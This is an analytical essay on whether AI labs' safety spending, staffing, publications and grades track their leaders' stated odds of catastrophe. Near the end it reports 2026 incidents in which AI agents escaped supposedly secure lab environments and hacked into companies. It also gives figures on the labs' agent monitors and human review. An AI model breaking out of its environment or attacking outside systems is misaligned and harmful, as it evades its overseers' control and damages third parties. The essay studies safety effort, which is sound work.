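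Grant totals also leave out labs' support for outside assessors that refuse their money, such as METR and Transluce. Labs that pay these assessors nothing aren't neglecting safety, because they can give them access instead, which costs too little to show up in any measure of safety spending.

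## How many people and publications go to safety

Outsiders can't see how a lab divides its chips between safety and other work, so several writers have counted people, job postings or publications instead. In March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. She thought the investment in safety roles looked like a "rounding error" beside the money going into more powerful systems.

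### Olson's count

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent of their combined staff of more than 11,000. It also gives reported figures of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

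OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). Its 200 safety staff were therefore about 4.4 percent of the company, compared with 2.7 percent at the other three labs combined. If OpenAI grew to 8,000 without hiring anyone for safety, its share would fall to 2.5 percent. To stay at 4.4 percent, it would need about 155 more safety staff among 3,500 new hires.

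Mentat notes that Olson doesn't disclose her counting method or define "safety". It's therefore hard to say whether 3.4 percent is too high or too low. A count based on job titles misses people who spend part of their time on safety, and people whose title is just "member of technical staff". A count that includes content moderators is too high as a measure of how many people work on keeping AI under human control.

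### Adding other kinds of staff

The count of safety staff rises sharply if it includes security, policy, and trust and safety (the staff who deal with fraud, harmful content and other abuse of a product).

Job postings give a rough idea of how much. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an anonymous analysis of job pages from May 2026, lists 58 trust-and-safety openings at OpenAI. It also lists 195 sales openings and says these were 29 percent of the total, which implies about 670 openings, so trust and safety made up 8.6 percent. If OpenAI's staff had the same mix as its postings, about 390 of its 4,500 employees would work on trust and safety. The table adds them to the reported safety staff, along with a security team of 100 and a policy team of 50, both invented for illustration:

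| Who counts as safety staff | People | Share of 4,500 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Reported safety staff | 200 | 4.4% |
| Plus security | 300 | 6.7% |
| Plus policy | 350 | 7.8% |
| Plus trust and safety | 740 | 16.4% |

The last row counts some people twice if the reported 200 already include trust-and-safety staff.

Job postings are also hard to classify. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* puts alignment and interpretability jobs under research, and combines AI safety with trust and safety and security engineering. Using that combined category as the safety share would leave out many jobs aimed at keeping AI under control and include jobs protecting the companies' servers.

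Jobs that almost everyone would call safety work can have little to do with the highest stated odds of catastrophe. In July, Anthropic was hiring analysts for nuclear, chemical and biological misuse, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s job ads read like a threat assessment*, and OpenAI was offering a base salary of up to $445,000 for a researcher on biological and chemical risks. People in these jobs guard against users who want to cause harm, not against a model that escapes control.

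### What the labs say, and what their postings show

Labs tend to overstate their safety staff, because each company chooses whom to count and has a reason to count generously. In 2023, Leike estimated that OpenAI had more than a hundred people, perhaps hundreds, working on safety for current models alone. The 2026 figure of 200 probably uses a different definition, so the two are hard to compare. If the definitions were the same, OpenAI's safety staff would have barely grown while the company grew several times over.

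Anthropic's plan to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety would increase its safety staff by nearly 60 percent, if that staff numbered at most 170 in March and has not grown since. Some of those engineers may work on security, but confirming that would require a published list of teams.

Job postings are public, and the companies write them for applicants, not critics. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings. For Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, analysed the openings at the leading labs in early March:

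| Share of open jobs | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and related, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

The article gives no separate figure for safety. If its research category includes safety, safety made up at most 12 percent of job openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its list, so it had about 700 openings in total, about 50 of them in research of any kind.

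The sales figures also make Olson's percentage a weaker measure of priorities. As Anthropic fills those jobs, safety's share of its staff will fall even if the company hires no more capability researchers. Safety staff as a share of research staff would be a better measure. If a fifth of OpenAI's employees did research (a guess) and the 200 were all among them, they would make up 22 percent of its researchers.

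Denain and Hutcheson warn that postings describe the jobs a company wants to fill, not the staff it has, and that one posting can lead to ten hires or none. Safety postings may be especially misleading. According to FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, the oldest of OpenAI's 749 open postings in August 2026 was for a researcher in "Robustness & Safety Training". It had been up for 3.2 years, since before OpenAI announced the Superalignment team. A posting for an alignment researcher had been up for two years. FirstIn thinks a posting stays open for months because the bar is high, the pay is wrong or nobody accepts. OpenAI may also leave these two up and hire through them repeatedly. Counting postings exaggerates safety hiring if FirstIn is right and understates it if OpenAI is hiring steadily.

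Counting job postings on a single day also overstates hiring for jobs that stay open longer. If alignment jobs stay open twice as long as jobs in model training, an equal number of hires in each will show up as twice as many alignment postings. Postings can also understate safety hiring, because employers often don't advertise the senior jobs that safety teams find hardest to fill, according to 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings*. A trend at one company is better evidence than a single count, because most of these biases stay roughly constant. Around the middle of 2025, 80,000 Hours reported that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the past year and more at Google DeepMind.

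### Counting publications

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, looked at what the labs publish:

1. A program collected the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 on Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.
2. Google's model Gemini Flash 3 estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else.
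3. Finke rounded the safety probability to yes or no. A title rated 40 percent safety, 35 percent capabilities and 25 percent other therefore counted as not safety, although safety was its likeliest topic.
4. For each company, Finke fitted a line made of straight segments to estimate how likely a publication was to be about safety at each date, with a 90 percent confidence interval.

Finke plots each company's share of safety publications over time instead of giving one percentage per company. Anthropic's share fell, in what Finke calls a "very robust downwards trend", while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke had expected Anthropic to be clearly ahead, but concluded that someone judging by current output alone might rank it level with OpenAI.

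The samples are too small to rank the labs with much confidence. OpenAI's 59 posts average six a year. If half of a lab's posts were about safety, the 90 percent margin of error on a single year's share would be about 34 percentage points either way for OpenAI, 20 for Anthropic with 17 posts a year, and 9 for Google DeepMind with 78 papers a year. Fitting a line across years narrows these margins, but in the LessWrong version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* Finke concedes that the confidence intervals overlap or almost overlap.

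Finke also warns against comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic, because its share is based on an index of ordinary papers, while theirs are based on front-page announcements. OpenAI also seems to have a higher bar for posting than Anthropic. Finke thinks Google DeepMind's share is the closest of the three to how researchers spend their time. Even that is doubtful because, as a reader pointed out on LessWrong, Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models. Those papers lower its safety share but don't reflect how it divides its work on frontier AI.

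Another reader noticed that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which the program had probably missed. If half of the 86 posts were about safety, adding 40 missing safety posts would raise the share from 50 to 66 percent. If Anthropic moved more of its safety posts to that site over the years, that alone could explain the downward trend. Finke accepted the criticism and planned a second version.

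The largest bias probably runs the other way and overstates safety's share. Labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models stronger, since rivals would use it, but many publish safety work freely. Suppose a lab spends 6 percent of its research effort on safety, and publishes half of its safety projects but only one in twenty of the rest. Safety would then make up 39 percent of its publications. If the lab began publishing one in ten of the rest, that share would fall to 24 percent, even though the lab still spent 6 percent of its effort on safety. Finke similarly suggests that Anthropic's decline happened because the people responsible for products such as its coding tool, Claude Code, have become more vocal.

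A lab can also choose not to publish safety work. Safety researchers Finke knows at Google DeepMind seem to have more trouble getting resources or permission to publish, so the lab's publications may understate their work. Finke suggests counting preprints next time and weighting each by its number of authors, which would measure effort more fairly but still miss work the labs keep secret.

### Teams that closed

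OpenAI's numbers are particularly hard to follow because it has closed or moved its safety teams several times since it disbanded Superalignment in May 2024. That August a former researcher said nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). In October OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI, and moved its members to other teams. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, left, saying that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" (Intelligibberish, *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing*, 2026).

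OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until February 2026. Its job was to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer first reported, in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, that the company had moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Çıtak (2026) reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* that OpenAI was spreading its safety and mission work across its research and product teams.

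The explanation that the work moved elsewhere may be true. Seven people are less than 0.2 percent of 4,500, so the closure hardly changes the safety share either way, and people promoting a mission statement may not belong in a safety count. But once OpenAI spreads a team across the company, outsiders who count staff by team will miss its members, while OpenAI can still include them. OpenAI also used a company-wide definition in its answer to the senators about the 20 percent pledge.

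The July 2026 reorganisation affected far more people. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, left. By Stan's count, this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research lead. The change could help safety staff, because Glaese may be able to win the kind of argument over chips that the Superalignment team lost. The risk is that she can also move people from safety to capability work without closing a team, so nobody outside OpenAI would notice.

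### People or chips

The share of research compute a lab spends on safety is probably a better measure of its priorities than its number of safety staff, mainly because most of the money goes to compute. If half of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research, its safety compute costs at least $1.2 billion a year, or about $7 million for each of 170 safety staff. Even if the company now had 500 safety staff, that would be $2.4 million each, six times a base salary of $400,000.

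Staff counts also leave out the growing amount of work done by AI agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive AI agents there worked six hours for every employee hour by August. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling about every month. The share of compute used for safety includes agents' safety work because agents run on chips. A lab could therefore double or halve its safety effort without changing its headcount.

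The Superalignment team is the best evidence for measuring safety effort by compute rather than headcount, since a count of its staff would not have shown that it was short of chips.

Staff counts, unlike compute figures, measure how many people can judge the results. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck on what agents produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. A lab that gave 20 percent of its research compute to a handful of safety researchers would mostly get results that nobody had time to read. So xAI's count of two or three safety staff is informative even without a percentage, because that is not a large effort under any definition of safety.

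## Do companies whose leaders state higher odds spend more on safety?

Leaders at only two of the five labs have put a number on the odds of catastrophe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said 25 percent, and Elon Musk of xAI has reportedly said as high as 20 percent. If leaders set budgets according to these odds, Anthropic should give the largest share of its resources to safety and xAI the next largest. Anthropic does come first on several measures of safety effort, but xAI comes last on every measure that covers it.

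### The five companies side by side

The grades in the last column come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies from A to F. "Unknown" means that the company hasn't published the figure and nobody has estimated it for that company alone.

| Company | Leader's stated odds | Safety share of research compute | Safety share of staff | Safety share of publications | Index grade (score) |
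|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | About 6% | Unknown | Falling, no single figure | C+ (2.66) |
| xAI | Up to 20% | Unknown | Unknown (two or three people) | Unknown | F (0.65) |
| OpenAI | No number | Unknown | About 4.4% | Rising, no single figure | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | No number | Unknown | Unknown | Rising slightly, no single figure | C (2.01) |
| Meta | No number | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | D+ (1.32) |

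Only two of the ten table cells for compute and staff contain a percentage, and they are for different companies. So nobody can tell whether ranking the companies by their leaders' stated odds would give the same order as ranking them by the share of compute they spend on safety.

The staff counts reported from Olson's column allow a rough comparison of the share of employees who work on safety. With three safety staff, xAI would need fewer than 70 employees to match OpenAI's share, so it almost certainly ranks below OpenAI, even though Musk has put a number on the odds of catastrophe and Altman hasn't. Anthropic's rank is unclear because the counts leave about 170 safety staff for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Even if all of them worked at Anthropic, its share would exceed OpenAI's only if it had fewer than about 3,800 employees in March.

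The share of labs' publications devoted to safety doesn't track their leaders' stated odds either. Finke's count in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI had about the same share by 2025, because Anthropic's had fallen while OpenAI's had risen.

Only the Index grades cover all five labs. If the three leaders without a number all think the risk is lower than Musk does, the odds rank Anthropic above each of the other four labs, and xAI above OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The grades agree with this ranking on the four pairs that include Anthropic and disagree on the other three, which is about what chance would give. The assumption is doubtful, since Google's Sundar Pichai has called the risk "pretty high". Without it, the odds rank only Anthropic and xAI, and the grades put those two in the same order, which would happen half the time by chance.

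### What the Safety Index measures

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. They include Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Each expert graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six results. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

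None of the indicators measures money, chips or headcount. The two that come closest to measuring spending are in the existential safety domain. One tracks the company's publications on extreme risks, such as work on interpretability or tests for dangerous capabilities, excluding capability research. The other covers support for outside safety researchers through grants, mentoring and access to models. If every indicator in a domain had equal weight, these two would make up a twelfth of the overall grade. A lab could therefore double its safety budget without changing its grade much.

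Publication counts for January 2023 to May 2026 are 46 for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI, 9 for Meta and none for xAI. These totals favor large companies because they aren't adjusted for size. Dividing the 2025 counts by Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's chips at the end of that year gives 1.7 papers per 100,000 H100-equivalents at Anthropic, about 0.6 at Google DeepMind, 0.5 at OpenAI and 0.1 at Meta. Anthropic's lead is larger on this measure, and xAI is still last.

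The companies rank differently on funding for outside research. The Future of Life Institute lists a Google DeepMind fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year, and $7.5 million that OpenAI committed in February 2026 to a fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic runs a paid fellowship, whose cost the Index doesn't give, and offers researchers free use of its models, usually worth $1,000. The Future of Life Institute found no such programme at Meta or xAI. Google DeepMind may well spend the most on outside research, though Hassabis has never given a number for the odds of catastrophe.

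The institute also sent companies a survey that asked how many technical staff worked on each safety team. Five companies replied, and only Z.ai, a Chinese lab, gave a number ("10+"). Anthropic and OpenAI listed their teams but not how many people were on them. xAI didn't reply, for the first time since the first edition.

Any match between leaders' stated odds and their companies' grades comes partly from the grading itself, because companies score higher on one indicator if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. With equal weights, that indicator is a tenth of one domain. Raising it from F to A would add less than 0.07 points to the overall score, which is small compared with Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI.

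The experts' general impressions of the companies could matter more. Finke writes that people in Finke's social circle generally rank Anthropic first, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied behind it, and Meta and xAI tied further down. The Index ranks them in nearly the same order, which may be because the reputations are accurate or because the graders share them.

### Musk's odds and xAI's record

The experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. They gave it an F for existential safety, governance and current harms, and under current harms they criticised it over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors. xAI ranks seventh of nine companies, down from fourth of eight in the previous edition, when it was behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2025). Some of that fall may be due to the Index adding indicators for safety incidents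 and military use to the current harms domain.

A five-point difference in odds can't explain the gap in safety spending between xAI and Anthropic. In the model where the best budget grows with the logarithm of the odds, if safety work is cheap (a k of $1 billion), a leader who puts the odds at 25 percent should spend only about 4 percent more than one who puts them at 20 percent.

Competition could explain a low safety budget at xAI, which had the fewest chips of the five labs at the end of 2025 and had to catch up. But Meta was also behind the leaders, and it rose from sixth place to fourth. It published a more detailed safety framework, answered the survey and produced nine papers on extreme risks. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has given no odds of catastrophe, so high stated odds can't explain the improvement.

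xAI's record shows that a leader's high stated odds of catastrophe don't guarantee a safety effort that outsiders can see. It doesn't prove that Musk is insincere, since he may think that safety teams do little good.

### Why a match would prove little

Even if all five leaders had given a number, a close match between the ranking by odds and the ranking by safety spending could have been chance. Five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways, and two unrelated rankings put at most one pair in a different order about 4 percent of the time, and at most two pairs about 12 percent of the time. Someone who compared the odds with six unrelated measures of safety effort would have about an even chance of finding at least one that differed on two pairs or fewer.

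Missing figures make the comparison less reliable, because the companies decide what to publish. Anthropic is the only lab whose share of compute used for safety is known, and its leader has stated the highest odds. If concern about AI leads companies to disclose, any comparison of disclosed figures will leave out the unconcerned ones. The Future of Life Institute has the same problem and acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

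A real correlation would also have several possible causes:

- Concern may cause spending. A leader who believes the risk is high moves chips and people to safety.
- Safety branding may cause both. A company that sells itself as the responsible choice gains customers and recruits from its leader's warnings as well as from its safety research.
- The staff may cause both. People who worry about AI choose to work at certain companies, where they do safety research and press their leaders to speak out.

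Some evidence supports the third explanation. In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for ways to slow AI development deliberately. Of the 1,134 signatures, 533 came from Anthropic employees, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic is much smaller than Google or Meta, so its staff are probably far more worried on average. But Amodei signed too, and some employees may have signed because he did.

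If branding is the cause, safety work that customers can see, such as papers and published policies, should grow faster than safety's share of compute, which they can't see. If the staff are the cause, safety spending should fall when worried employees leave, even if the leader's stated odds stay the same. OpenAI's Superalignment team loosely fits the staff explanation, since most of Kahn's sources said its trouble getting chips grew worse after Sutskever stopped coming to work.

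Safety spending could also affect the stated odds. In his November essay, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, and says the risk depends on what developers do. A leader who thinks this way should state lower odds after a successful increase in safety work. If two leaders started out equally worried, the one whose company had since spent more on safety could therefore state lower odds. One company's spending can't change the odds much, though, because they also include the risk from its rivals' models.

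### Anthropic before and after

Comparing a company with itself at different dates avoids some of these problems. Anthropic's brand, its founders and its way of counting safety work change slowly, so they can't easily explain a sudden change in its safety share.

Amodei's stated odds of catastrophe rose between July 2023 and September 2025. But Anthropic has published the share of its compute that goes to safety for only one week, in July 2026, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

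The Index's publication counts go back further. The last column multiplies the first five months of 2026 by 2.4 to give a full-year rate:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | 2026 as a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 19 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 17 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

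Anthropic's output of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, mostly before Amodei raised his stated odds of catastrophe, and then stayed flat. Its compute spending grew about fifteen-fold over the same two years, so safety papers per dollar of compute fell by about four-fifths. This doesn't show that the share of spending on safety fell, because papers aren't expected to grow in proportion to compute. The counts are also too small to detect a moderate change, since the eight papers of early 2026 could easily have been five or eleven by chance. The list also comes from two groups, with the AI Lab Watch project covering the years up to July 2025 and the institute adding the rest.

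The clearest change at Anthropic after September 2025 was a weaker safety commitment, despite Amodei's higher odds. Since 2023, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training or delay releases whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company argued that the risk depends on several developers, and that strong measures by one of them could be counterproductive if taken regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic now promises a delay only while it believes it has a significant lead.

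A promise to pause isn't spending, but keeping it could have been a bigger sacrifice than any safety budget, because a lab that stops training gives up its lead as well as money. The new policy requires more in other ways, though these requirements cost much less than a pause. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months and get outside reviewers when it heavily redacts a report on a highly capable model.

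The retreat is weaker evidence about Amodei's beliefs because other labs made similar changes. Google DeepMind first wrote that it "would" put development on hold, then that a response "may" involve doing so, and it has made no such commitment since version 3.0 of its framework. Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its highest risk level. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets these changes as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have replaced it. Four companies whose leaders describe the risk very differently all loosened their commitments, which suggests competitive pressure more than any one leader's beliefs. xAI still commits in writing to fully shutting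 down a dangerous system, but the experts found no procedure linking its risk thresholds to release decisions.

### After the summer's incidents

The 2026 break-ins allow a sharper test because their dates are known. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. A lab that took the danger more seriously afterwards should have devoted a larger share of its spending to safety that autumn.

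Anthropic's July measurement could serve as the "before" figure, since the company took it before disclosing its own incidents, but there is no "after" figure yet. Anthropic has announced that it will move more than 100 engineers to safety, which would raise safety's share of its staff unless it hires even faster elsewhere. It also delayed pretraining by six weeks after the incidents. But it had said in August that it didn't need to slow down, and the delay came more than two months after Amodei's September essay.

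Anthropic's research speed doesn't settle the matter either. METR compared it with the previous year's, and that comparison can't show whether the pace changed between August and October. METR also noted that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic's monitoring figures have the same gap. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, according to IT之家. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and staff review the 50 or so with the highest priority. One month's figures don't show whether the incidents changed anything. If Anthropic published the number of staff reviews every month, outsiders could see whether human oversight kept up with the agents' work.

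The best evidence that safety spending rose after an incident comes from OpenAI. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI already monitored its standard internal coding agents with one of its strongest reasoning models before the break-in at Hugging Face. In August it announced the new system for its riskiest work, which increases that work's compute by about 20 percent, and it paused some training for two weeks. Compute for safety therefore rose within weeks, unless the new system replaced one that used just as much.

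OpenAI's spending increase isn't evidence that higher stated odds lead to higher spending, because Altman has never given odds. His starkest public warning, to the UN Security Council in September, came after the increase. The break-in probably caused both the increase and at least some of the warning. OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to stop its agents from attacking other companies.

OpenAI's earlier history suggests the opposite. Its warnings were already severe in 2023, yet its Superalignment team reportedly received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. OpenAI's publications on extreme risks rose from 2 to 12 in 2024, the year it closed the team. Papers come out months after the work, so the 2024 figure probably includes much work that the team did before it closed. OpenAI's $7.5 million in outside grants in February 2026 was less than its $10 million programme of 2023,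 and equals 0.015 percent of its expected compute bill for 2026.

### The data that would answer the question

A proper test needs the same figures from several labs over several years:

1. Each leader's yearly answer to one question about a specific event by a specific date, such as the chance that AI kills most people by 2040.
2. Safety's share of research compute and of all compute, under one strict definition, with mixed-purpose work listed separately.
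3. Safety staff as a share of research staff, under the same definition.
4. An outside auditor's check of the figures.

Some of this is feasible. Anthropic has proposed its measurements as a way for the public to track development at frontier labs, and Larsen and Dean have designed an audited disclosure that labs could publish every two weeks. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of an annual series, assesses the company's progress on the technical problems of AI safety, among other goals. A compute share would fit in this series if the company kept the definition fixed or recalculated old figures whenever the definition changed.

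If a lab's safety share typically varies by 1.5 percentage points either side of its average from week to week, a single week's figure isn't enough to tell whether the share has really risen from 6 to 7 percent. Averaging over a 13-week quarter reduces the error to about 0.4 points, so a rise of about 1.2 points from one quarter to the next would be detectable. The true error is probably larger, because large training runs last for months and shift the share throughout.

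Several labs have to report for the same years because some events affect them all. If Anthropic's safety share rose from 6 to 9 percent in the year after Amodei raised his odds, the increase would look like a response. But if the share also rose by two points at labs whose leaders hadn't changed their odds, only one point of Anthropic's increase could be due to his change.

Leaders rarely change their stated odds, so evidence can only build up slowly. Amodei has given two numbers, two years apart. If five leaders each changed theirs every two years, three years of disclosures would cover seven or eight changes. Even if odds had no effect on spending, the safety share would move in the predicted direction after at least six of eight changes about 14 percent of the time, and after at least seven about 4 percent of the time. Disclosures starting in 2027 could therefore give a convincing answer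 by about 2030, but only if the safety share moved in the predicted direction after nearly every change.
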